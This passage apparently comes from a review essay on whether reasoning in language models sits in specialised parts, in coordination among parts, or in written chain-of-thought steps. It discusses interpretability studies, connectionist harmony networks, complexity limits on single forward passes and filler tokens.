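Han and colleagues suggest that training may divide a network in this way because this reduces interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social inference, signals for the two could interfere with each other when the model processed a text that needed both, and training on one could disrupt the other. In brains, specialisation might also save energy, because fewer neurons need to be active at once. Language model training does not reward keeping neurons inactive, so saving energy cannot be the only reason specialisation develops.

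### Several faculties or one

The study supports specialisation, but not a single reasoning faculty. Neurons that matter for arithmetic matter little for judging whether someone is proud or ashamed, even though both tasks require inference. A defender of the faculty view could instead argue for a narrower faculty of formal reasoning, since arithmetic, logic and code share neurons. Or she could point out that language overlaps with the other domains by only 1.0%, compared with 4.7% for physical reasoning, which suggests that the three kinds of reasoning share more with one another than with language. But they still share much less than tasks within a domain do.

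The domains are also less separate than the main comparison suggests. Two random sets containing 0.1% of a network's neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so an overlap of 3.0% across domains is roughly sixty times the chance level. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They reply that a larger selection includes neurons with little influence on the task, and that larger sets necessarily overlap more. That is fair, but the neurons they added still affected behaviour. In one 32-billion-parameter model, intervening on the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains.

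A more serious difficulty is that the intervention gives neurons values that favour the wrong answer instead of removing them. Han and colleagues prefer this method because the model could normally produce those values, but they acknowledge that it is "actively misleading". They also tried two kinds of removal on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Giving the formal reasoning neurons misleading values lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting them to their average values lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. Removal still did much more damage within the domain than outside it, where scores fell by less than one point. So these neurons influence formal reasoning selectively, but the model can do most of it without them. By definition, losing a faculty should do more harm than that. The harm may be small because the rest of the faculty lies outside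 the top 0.1%, or because other parts can take over.

Attribution at the last position also favours neurons that act just before the answer. It covers only feed-forward neurons, so these results would not include the attention heads that combine the two comparisons in the height puzzle.

### A few directions that decide a syllogism

Kean and Boix-Adsera studied the residual stream rather than neurons, asking how few of its directions a model needs to judge an argument. Each of their problems has two premises and a proposed conclusion. In one, the premises are that the desk is pink and that if the desk is cool then it is pink, and the conclusion is that the desk is cool. The model has to answer 1 if the reasoning is valid and 2 if it is not. Here the answer is 2, because a desk that isn't cool could also be pink. They tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B on 10,720 such problems, in many phrasings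 and with both real and made-up words.

At a chosen layer, Kean and Boix-Adsera replaced the stream *h* at every position with

*μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)*

where *μ* is the average stream over unrelated text and *U* is a matrix whose columns are a few directions at right angles to one another. Multiplying by *UUᵀ* keeps the part of *h − μ* that lies along those directions and discards the rest. With two directions in Qwen3-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,094 hold only their average values. The remaining layers then run as usual. The method adjusts *U* until the model's probabilities for the next token match those of the intact model on the logic problems, and looks for the smallest number of directions that still works.

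Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. With only these directions kept, accuracy on syllogisms stayed at about 0.99, while factual knowledge, memory for words and arithmetic fell to chance or below. Kean and Boix-Adsera then did the opposite, using

*μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)*

which removes the chosen directions and keeps everything else (*I* is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged). Accuracy on syllogisms dropped from 0.99 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. The other tasks were almost unaffected, and so were the model's predictions of ordinary text. The same directions worked for phrasings that the method had not used to find them, and for nonsense words, so the effect doesn't depend on particular vocabulary.

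This is close to what damage to a faculty for logic should look like, and it is much sharper than the result for deleted neurons. But the projection acts only after 21 or 22 layers have processed the premises normally, and by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, a simple probe can already tell valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly. The two directions may therefore only carry the verdict "valid" to later layers, in which case removing them would leave the machinery that computes it intact. That machinery might include the attention heads that other researchers have found to handle abstract symbols, and it could be spread across the earlier layers and also serve other tasks.

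Kean and Boix-Adsera tested a simpler version of this worry, that the directions only control whether the model writes "1" or "2". They gave the models the same general knowledge questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. In the last layer they tested in Qwen3-8B, removing the logic directions reduced accuracy to zero with the numbered labels but did not reduce it with the lettered ones, so the directions do control the label in that layer. At layer 22, removing them did not reduce accuracy much with either set of labels. This rules out the label as an explanation at layer 22, but the directions could still control the verdict there.

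Their plots suggest that the two models differ. In Qwen3-8B, the activations along the two directions separate valid from invalid arguments, as expected if the directions encode a verdict. In Gemma-4-12B, the activations cluster by type of argument, and a probe reads validity almost perfectly only at layer 24, after the layer where the single direction already matters. Gemma's direction may therefore encode something that the model uses to reach the verdict. Removing the directions and asking the model to complete an argument instead of judging it could test this. If the removal affects only the verdict, the model should still finish "All trains are clean, and this is a train, so it is" with "clean".

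Results on multi-step deduction give the faculty view mixed support. In one of the comparison tasks, the model learns that all blints are snicks, all snicks are cumps and so on, and has to say whether Hannah, who is a blint, belongs to some other category. Removing the logic directions reduced accuracy on this task, and so did keeping only those directions. The first result supports the faculty view because the harm from removal extends beyond single-step syllogisms, but the second means that the logic directions are not enough for a chain of inferences. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not explain the result. It is also harder to interpret for Qwen3-8B, which got only 74% of these problems right without either intervention.

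Han and colleagues found that logic shares neurons with arithmetic, which seems to conflict with Kean and Boix-Adsera's finding that a model that has lost logic can still multiply. The multiplication problems used only single digits, though, and a model can recall that four times nine is 36 without calculating it. Kean and Boix-Adsera also leave open whether syllogisms pass through the shared workspace that researchers at Anthropic have described. Until someone tests a wider range of problems, the evidence supports the claim that models need a compact signal to judge simple arguments, but not the broader claim that they have a reasoning faculty.

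### Arithmetic, grammar and the limits of separation

The most careful controls for wording come from Kisako and colleagues, who compared circuits for arithmetic and grammar in five models with up to eight billion parameters. Their circuits consist of connections between parts, chosen by a refined version of attribution patching. Besides counting shared connections, they tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They kept the circuit's connections as they were on the original prompt, replaced all others with their values on an altered prompt, and measured how much of the right answer survived:

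*transfer = (score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (score on the original prompt − score on the altered prompt)*

The score is typically the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A transfer of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, even though one answer is "5" and the other is "five". The circuit for writing "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it was different, although the prompt contains the same expression. The circuit therefore depends more on the task than on the symbols the model reads or writes. This also supports Han and colleagues' argument, because their controls compare the wording of prompts and do not rule out neurons that simply prepare a certain kind of answer, such as a numeral.

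Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, so linguists might expect the circuits that process them to overlap. Kisako and colleagues then tested this by asking the models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. But the circuit for finding the first part to calculate could not do whole calculations well either, and the circuits for whole calculations could not reliably find that part. If a single faculty did arithmetic the way people learn to at school, these circuits should have more in common. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models use rules of thumb or compute several terms at once. They also warn that a few shared connections may matter a great deal, so low overlap does not establish independence.

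Low overlap between two tasks' circuits does not necessarily mean that the tasks rely on separate faculties. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Some tasks involved the form of language, such as grammar, and others involved its functions, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for form and function overlapped little, but circuits for different form tasks also overlapped little with one another. By this measure, there was no unified language system to contrast with reasoning. Form and function separated only when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Even that division does not isolate reasoning, because the function group also includes factual recall.

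Within language, damage that looks selective can turn out not to be. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging different regions of a model causes different kinds of picture-naming errors, much as in stroke patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less clear separation in 11 models that retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. In most cases, a search program found sets of attention heads that, when switched off, made the output resemble either Broca's aphasia (broken grammar) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). The sets for the two conditions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, about three times what chance would produce, and the study describes the functions as densely entangled.

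The damage did not have the same effect on new prompts either. Models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage showed the intended condition in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, though their language was worse in general. A program that searches for damage with a certain effect can evidently find damage that has the effect on one prompt but rarely on others. Kean and Boix-Adsera's result is robust by that standard, because it held for new phrasings and invented words. The entanglement in the aphasia study is also between two functions of language, so it does not contradict a separation between language and reasoning. It does show that separation at one level does not imply separation at the next level down.

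### One matrix in every attention block

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, make the boldest claim about where reasoning is located. They propose that it depends mainly on the output projection, the matrix in each attention block that transforms the heads' outputs before they are added to the residual stream. They conjecture that other parts of the model are mainly responsible for fluent conversation.

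Shao and Wu began by comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other component. They then copied only that matrix, in every layer, from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters into its predecessor. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. Copying other components reduced accuracy to zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of four correct answers. In a model with seven billion parameters, copying the matrix did not improve accuracy on hard mathematics. They attribute this to a mismatch in the parts that rescale the stream.

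For larger models they turned to training, updating only the output projections, the rescaling parameters, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the competition from 16.7% to 36.7%, the same as training every weight. On a test of graduate-level science the model reached 52.0%, against 59.1% for full training. Training the output projection is an efficient way to improve a model's mathematics. But they did not train other components of similar size on their own, so the results don't show that the output projection is a better component to train than the others.

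In a final experiment, Shao and Wu set parts of a model to zero and checked whether it could still hold a conversation. It could when they zeroed the output projections in layers 5 to 30, but usually not when they did the same to other components. They judged this mainly from one conversation. Zeroing an output projection also stops every attention head in that layer from adding anything to the residual stream, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the matrix from that of the heads that feed it. Nor did it test whether the damage had removed reasoning and little else. Every task that uses attention uses this matrix, so it is unlikely to be reserved for reasoning. Shao and Wu note that they tested few model families and that some of their evidence is qualitative.

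*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general candidate than the studies of logic or arithmetic do. The researchers computed a steering vector from questions that need reasoning, such as sums, and questions that need only recall, such as the capital of a country. This direction separated the two kinds of question in four model families and across subjects and languages. Adding it to the residual stream improved performance on reasoning tasks. But the direction may only signal that a question calls for reasoning, while other parts of the model do the reasoning. Programming questions, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary, so the direction may adjust how much the model relies on each rather than turn on a separate faculty.

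### Answers without working

Nearly all the evidence for specialised parts comes from problems that a model answers immediately. Han and colleagues measured the probability of short continuations, Kisako and colleagues scored the first token in their main experiments, and Kean and Boix-Adsera turned off the chain of thought and asked for a single digit. The advantage of these tests is that the model can't use written steps, so it has to do any reasoning in its activations. Shao and Wu did test long solutions, but their method compares whole components and does not follow a solution from one step to the next.

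Short answers leave out much of what people mean by reasoning. In a twenty-step proof, a model must choose what to try next, keep track of what it has established and notice when a step has failed. A part of the model that did these things for every subject would be the strongest candidate for a general reasoning faculty, but none of these experiments could have shown whether such a part exists.

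Kean and Boix-Adsera defend their choice to study single conditional inferences by arguing that each is an atom of reasoning, which researchers should understand before they study longer arguments. They say a study of longer arguments would test whether successive steps all use the same few directions, whether each step uses different ones, or whether the result depends on how the steps interact. If the same directions served a step of algebra, a step about people's motives and a step about falling objects, that would be good evidence for one faculty. The separation that Han and colleagues found between those domains makes this less likely. In their example, solving a detective story takes deduction, physics and guesses about motives, so a network with separate parts for each would still need some way to combine their results.

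## The case for internal coordination

On the coordination view, inference happens when a network combines the results of its different parts. The view descends from connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that models thought with networks of simple units rather than stored rules. In the 1980s, connectionists used networks small enough to draw on a page to work out how such units could reach a conclusion together.

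### Settling on an answer

Psychologists often explained everyday inference with schemata, packages of general knowledge stored in memory. Someone who hears that a room contains a stove guesses that it also contains a refrigerator, because her schema for kitchens includes both. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues argued that memory contains no such packages. They asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices and three other kinds of room, and to say which of 40 descriptors, such as "bed" or "very small", applied to each. Each descriptor became a unit in a network. Two units got a positive connection if their descriptors tended to occur together, as stoves and refrigerators do, and a negative one if they tended to occur apart. The network represents a kitchen only as a group of units that tend to switch one another on, with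 no unit for the kitchen itself.

Rumelhart and colleagues score how well a state of the network fits together with a quantity they call goodness:

*G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ sᵢaᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the activation of unit *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between units *i* and *j*, and *sᵢ* is the outside evidence for unit *i*. The first sum includes each pair of units once. Two active units raise the score if the weight between them is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. Smolensky calls a closely related measure harmony, and physicists call the negative of *G* energy.

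Each unit adds up its own evidence and the weighted activations of its neighbours, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. That total is how much *G* would rise if the unit switched on, so no update ever lowers *G*, even though no unit has to compute it. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that this holds as long as the weights are the same in both directions and the units update one at a time. The network settles when no single change would raise *G*.

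### Three units and a contradiction

In a case like Harman's, someone believes that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, and then sees that Cy is taller than Ana. A network of three units can select which belief to give up. Unit AB stands for "Ana is taller than Ben" and has evidence of 5. Unit BC stands for "Ben is taller than Cy" and has evidence of 3. Unit CA stands for "Cy is taller than Ana" and starts with no evidence. Any two of these claims rule out the third, so the weight between each pair of units is −2.

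| Step | Total for the unit that updates | Units on afterwards | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she sees Cy | – | AB, BC | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 |
| Evidence for CA rises to 6 | CA: 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so it switches on | AB, BC, CA | 5 + 3 + 6 − 6 = 8 |
| BC updates | BC: 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so it switches off | AB, CA | 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 |

After that, nothing changes: AB has a total of 3 and CA a total of 4, so both stay on, and BC stays off. With these numbers, the network reaches this state from any starting state. The two remaining claims put Cy first, Ana second and Ben last, although no unit stands for that order or for "Cy is tallest". BC switched off only because its evidence was weaker than the opposition from the other two.

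The example also shows a weakness. The network subtracts 2 for holding the first two beliefs together, even though they are compatible, because each weight can connect only two units and the contradiction involves three. Rumelhart and colleagues accept that some computations need extra units that receive no outside input. Something must also turn the final pattern into a spoken answer.

A network can also settle into a wrong answer. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network of 16 units for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as facing left or right. With weak input, the network almost always settled into one of the two normal readings, out of 65,536 possible on-off patterns. With strong input, it sometimes settled into an impossible cube with two front faces. That state was a local peak, meaning that changing any one unit would have made it worse, even though better states existed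 elsewhere.

### From perception to argument

Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, extends the idea from perception to inference in general. In his example, a diner with a headache asks the waitress for an aspirin, though he has never had a headache in a restaurant before. Smolensky suggests that the diner has no script for this, and that small fragments of knowledge about restaurants and headaches become active together because they fit the situation. In Smolensky's model, the probability of a conclusion is proportional to *e*^(*H*/*T*), where *H* is the harmony of the state that contains it and *T* is a setting called temperature. If harmony worked like *G* in the table, the final state would be about 2.7 times as likely as the state before it at a temperature of 1, and about 55 times as likely at 0.25.

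Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, define coherence in terms of constraints, without a network. They divide a set of elements, such as beliefs, into those a person accepts and those she rejects. A positive constraint between two elements is satisfied if both are on the same side, and a negative one if they are on opposite sides. The coherence of the division is the total weight of the satisfied constraints. Thagard and Verbeurgt apply this to scientific explanation, ethics, planning and first impressions, including how people make sense of a description like "Mafia nun".

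They also prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. A set of 100 beliefs has more than 10³⁰ possible divisions. Real minds and networks would therefore have to approximate. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, the philosopher Cory Wright finds conceptual confusions in the claim that people make inferences by computing coherence. One difficulty is that if people use a shortcut that often misses the most coherent view, they are not computing maximum coherence, and it is unclear what the theory says they do.

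Proofs and long calculations also seem to need one step after another, while settling happens all at once. Rumelhart and colleagues reply that each settled state can change the input, which starts another round of settling. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822, but anyone who has learned the method can see that the first digit to write down is a 6. Once it is on paper, the next step is just as easy to see. They add that people can also imagine the paper, or argue with an imagined opponent and "perhaps even be convinced by it". Written steps therefore already had a large part in formal reasoning in this early version of the coordination view.

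### How well a transformer fits the picture

A transformer's knowledge is also in its weights, and the residual stream adds up contributions from many heads and neurons, so several weak pieces of evidence for "Ana" can produce a high score. The last step, sampling the next token, has the same form as Smolensky's formula. Each token gets a probability proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), and *T* is again called the temperature. But each score belongs to one token and does not measure how well the whole state of the network fits together.

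The analogy fails on its most important point, because a forward pass has no settling loop. In the three-unit network, BC switched off in response to CA, and the other units could then respond to BC. In a transformer, each layer runs once. A late layer that detects a contradiction cannot send a correction back to an early layer in the same pass, and the pass ends after the last layer even if the activations are still changing. The weights are not symmetric either, so nothing guarantees that each layer improves on the one before it by any measure like *G*. Training might still produce layers that behave like rounds of settling, though a model with 32 layers would have at most 32 rounds. The architecture does not imply that such rounds exist, so researchers would have to find them in the activations.

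Writing text does create a loop, but the loop is more like the imagined argument than like settling. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, without most of the pattern that produced it.

### Four things called coordination

Researchers use "coordination" and related words for at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One is agreement across layers, or internal consistency, which means that different layers favour the same answer. Some researchers measure it to predict whether an answer is correct, and others train models to increase it. But agreement is weak evidence of where the answer came from. If a small reasoning faculty worked out the order of heights in layer 10 and later layers merely carried the result, those layers would agree perfectly.

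Agreement among parallel pathways, where different heads and neurons push towards the same answer by separate routes, comes closest to internal coordination as the view defines it, provided that the pathways also do other jobs. Agreement among sampled answers means that a model gives the same answer on repeated runs. This is the stability in Broome's account, and a model can have it without comparing anyone's height.

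The last kind is an exchange among voices in the written text, where a chain of thought contains questions, objections or changes of course. The voices may disagree more than they agree. Because the exchange takes place in the output, it does not show how the parts of the network interact.

### Voices in the chain of thought

The main evidence about such voices comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They propose that reasoning models do better partly because their chains of thought simulate a discussion among different perspectives, and they connect this to Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for argument. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models not trained for reasoning. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count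 conversational behaviours in the chains of thought. When they compared answers to the same problem and adjusted for length, repeated question-and-answer sequences were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's text than in the text of DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model. Repeated changes of perspective were 21.3 points more common.

Gemini identified the voices by estimating how many perspectives each text contained and assigning every token to one of them. It also filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective and described that perspective's expertise. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's answer to one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

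Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. Gemini assigned 82% of tokens to the right person in two-person debates and 69% in four-person debates. This is good evidence that Gemini can separate voices when there are several. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test does not show how often Gemini would find several voices in a monologue. Kim and colleagues also checked the descriptions of expertise against the speakers' biographies, but they report no such check for the personality scores.

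Their steering experiment tested whether conversation causes better answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they chose a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" when someone in a conversation is surprised. They added its direction to the residual stream at layer 15 while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

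Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made self-questioning, changes of perspective and checking of results more common. Subtracting it made all three rarer but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. If the model depended heavily on its internal discussion, suppressing that discussion should have lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

The control experiment also suggests that conversation in general explains only a small part of the gain. Kim and colleagues steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, and the conversational features raised accuracy by 4.17 points more on average. The surprise feature raised it by 27.7 points. That feature may work mainly by making the model stop and check, which could help whether or not the text sounds like a discussion. Their statistical analysis attributes about a fifth of the effect to checking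 and three other problem-solving habits, but does not identify what accounts for the rest.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the voices in the model's activations. When they added the surprise feature, text of the same length activated a wider range of features they had classed as related to personality or expertise. But those two classes cover 20,891 of the 32,768 features, so the result may show little more than that the text became more varied.

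In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small base model on Countdown puzzles, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common although neither was rewarded. Reconciliation hardly increased, which suggests that the voices competed more than they reached agreement. In another version, the model first learned from examples written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue version 28%. The gap was larger in a second model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. This is stronger evidence than the steering result, because both versions saw the same problems with correct answers. But dialogues probably also contain more corrections and second attempts, which may explain the advantage.

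It is unclear how much of the reasoning models' advantage comes from conversation. Kim and colleagues put the share at over 60% in one version of their abstract, but give no figure in other versions. They also decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. A simpler possibility is that the model contains no distinct reasoners and has learned that words like "wait" tend to come before useful checking.

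### A coordination layer outside the model

In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2025) accepts that coordination turns stored patterns into reasoning but denies that language models have it. He describes the model as a store of patterns that works like fast, automatic thinking, and argues that even training for reasoning only reshapes the store. Separate software has to choose the relevant patterns, check that the written steps support the answer, remember earlier commitments, and decide when to answer, revise or refuse. If Chang is right, the coordination is external, and a model working alone does not reason in his sense.

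Chang represents the first of these jobs with a score:

*S = ρ − d − γ log k*

Here *ρ* is how strongly the prompt supports a rule, *d* is how unstable the output is when the prompt changes slightly, *k* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *γ* sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows whichever rule has the higher score. In Chang's example, a prompt uses the minus sign to mean addition, giving "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7". Every leading model he tested then answered 11 to "8 − 3", because two examples were enough for the new rule to beat the usual one. But Chang estimates support from how often sampled answers agree, and instability from how much they vary. Because the score is computed from the model's behaviour, it may describe that behaviour without explaining it, and Chang calls the framework descriptive.

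The evidence for the full system is limited. On 100 mathematics problems with false hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint 11.4% of the time on its own and never when run with Chang's software, which still accepted 88% of valid hints. But an independent checker that triggers another attempt would probably help whether reasoning is a separate faculty or internal coordination.

On a test of causal judgement, leading models scored at least 96% for safety on questions about what people observe, but 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Chang predicts that no model will narrow this gap to 10 points through scale or training for reasoning alone, and says his central claim would be refuted if one did. GPT-5.2, which scored 20% on the harder questions, is no longer a current model, so the prediction should be tested again.

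### What the coordination view must forbid

Critics of the coordination view can object that it fits any result. If damage to a model impairs everything, defenders can say that its parts worked together, and if it impairs only logic, they can say that the damaged part made a special contribution to the whole. They can also count both agreement between layers and debate between voices as coordination. Smolensky acknowledges part of the problem when he describes harmony theory as a mathematical language for stating theories of cognition, much as group theory is a language for stating theories of particles. His later article *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* adds that parallel processes can look like rules applied in sequence at a higher level of description, so even rule-like behaviour would be compatible with the view.

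Explaining something as constraint satisfaction rules out possible outcomes if the constraints are specified. For example, the weights of the Necker cube network allow it to settle in very few of its 65,536 states. A coordination theory of language models would have to specify as clearly which parts interact and what happens when they conflict.

The internal coordination view must at least rule out a separate faculty. The neurons that Han and colleagues found for formal reasoning, and the two directions that Kean and Boix-Adsera found for syllogisms, are already evidence against the claim that no part of a model is reserved for any kind of reasoning. A supporter can reply that deleting the neurons lowered scores by only a few points and that the directions may only encode a verdict. She should also say in advance how large a selective loss of reasoning would change her mind.

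The coordination view also requires that the parts do not act independently. If replacing one head has the same effect whatever the other heads are doing, each head contributes independently, and their consistency with one another explains nothing. The four-run patching test that Kadu and colleagues describe can detect this independence. But finding an interaction would not establish coordination, because the parts of a separate faculty could also interact.

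A more demanding test would combine activations that support the same answer but are inconsistent with each other. A researcher could run the model on "Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cy" and replace half of the relevant activations with those from "Ana is taller than Cy, Cy is taller than Ben". Ana is the tallest in both, but Ben and Cy swap places. As a control, she could take the replacements from "Ana is bigger than Ben, Ben is bigger than Cy", which keeps the order. If inference depends on mutually consistent activity, the conflicting patch should lower the score for "Ana" more than the control does. If the score stays equally high with both patches, the model did not need a consistent order to find the tallest person, and the coordination view is wrong about this puzzle.

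## The case that written steps and extra computation do the work

Most of the evidence for specialised parts comes from models that had to answer immediately, and a single forward pass has no loop that would let those parts converge on an answer. Many researchers therefore look for the source of reasoning in the tokens a model produces before its answer. Some hold the text view, that reasoning happens in the written steps, such as "Ana is taller than Cy". Others hold the computation view, that such a sentence helps only because producing it lets the network perform more operations in sequence, and that any other way of supplying those operations would help as much.

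In both views, the network still makes inferences, because a forward pass has to produce each written step. The text view is therefore more plausible as a claim about long problems, where the written steps combine many small inferences into one that no single pass could make.

### Why one pass runs out of steps

Suppose a prompt lists a series of shuffles of five cups and asks where the third cup ends up. A person would write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, but a model that has to answer at once can't do that. The task is harder than adding up a long list of numbers because the order of the shuffles matters. The model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a long enough list can't be handled this way with a fixed number of layers.

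Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove this limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of simple logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Composing a list of shuffles of five objects falls outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, which includes composing the shuffles if *T* grows in proportion to the length of the list.

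The proof gives each gate its own token. In each pass, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the prompt or from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The result then enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model needs only enough layers to compute one gate.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shuffle problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five cups. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers trained another version to predict the partial results without feeding them back in as input. Only the version that could read its own partial results solved the task well.

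The theorem has limited relevance to everyday prompts. It concerns lists of any length, so it doesn't show that a model with 32 layers must fail on 1,000 shuffles, for which ten rounds might be enough. It proves that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and the proof relies on storing the circuit's wiring diagram in the network's position codes. The limit doesn't apply to the height puzzle because the puzzle needs so few operations.

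A short chain of thought adds little even in theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that what a transformer can do barely expands if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but clearly expands if it grows in proportion to the length itself. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of short chains to how few are possible. Ten steps with two options each allow only 1,024 chains, and a network could check all of them at the same time.

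Experiments have tested how much reasoning fits into one pass. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) told 18 models to answer an unrelated question in, say, Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, so the model had to make the comparison before writing its first word. GPT-4.5 did best, choosing the right language about 75% of the time, although they could not exclude the possibility that models used rules of thumb. Later models can do much more. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report that GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of sums with five to seven nested operations without written working. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they could not set the start of GPT-5.5's answers as they did for most other models. Still, a strong text view, on which models can't reason without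 writing, is no longer tenable for problems of this size.

### Text that carries results without explaining them

A more careful version of the text view separates what the tokens do from what they mean in English. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would write whatever she needs to continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else understands, and leave out most of the calculations she did in her head.

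In symbols, the process is

*Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)*

where *Sₖ* is the text after *k* steps, *M* is the network, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The text is the state of the process, meaning everything that one pass hands to the next. Software does save some activations from earlier positions, but only to save time, since the network could recompute them from the text.

Levy and colleagues' main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so the program needs the first five to compute 42. But the numbers it writes do not show how it got 42, because they leave out the multiplications. Another program could add ten to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract ten whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but anyone who took its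 written numbers at face value would misunderstand them.

These examples show that tokens can carry a calculation forward without describing it, but not that language models use private codes. A sentence such as "Ana is taller than Cy" may affect the next pass as its English meaning suggests, and finding out how often this happens requires experiments with planted hints and altered steps. The account predicts that text that never varies, such as a row of identical dots, carries no results from one pass to the next. If dots improve a model's answers, the improvement must have another source.

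### Dots in place of words

Researchers call such text filler tokens. Tests on commercial models in 2023 found no benefit from them, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can benefit from them. They trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. With dots between the list and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy on problems that it could not learn to solve without them.

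Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could make this possible. Each dot's position computes the sum of one pair of items, and the next layer checks every pair for a matching third item, so all the pairs can be handled at once. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also contained written solutions that split the problem into independent parts in the same way. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people work through a problem.

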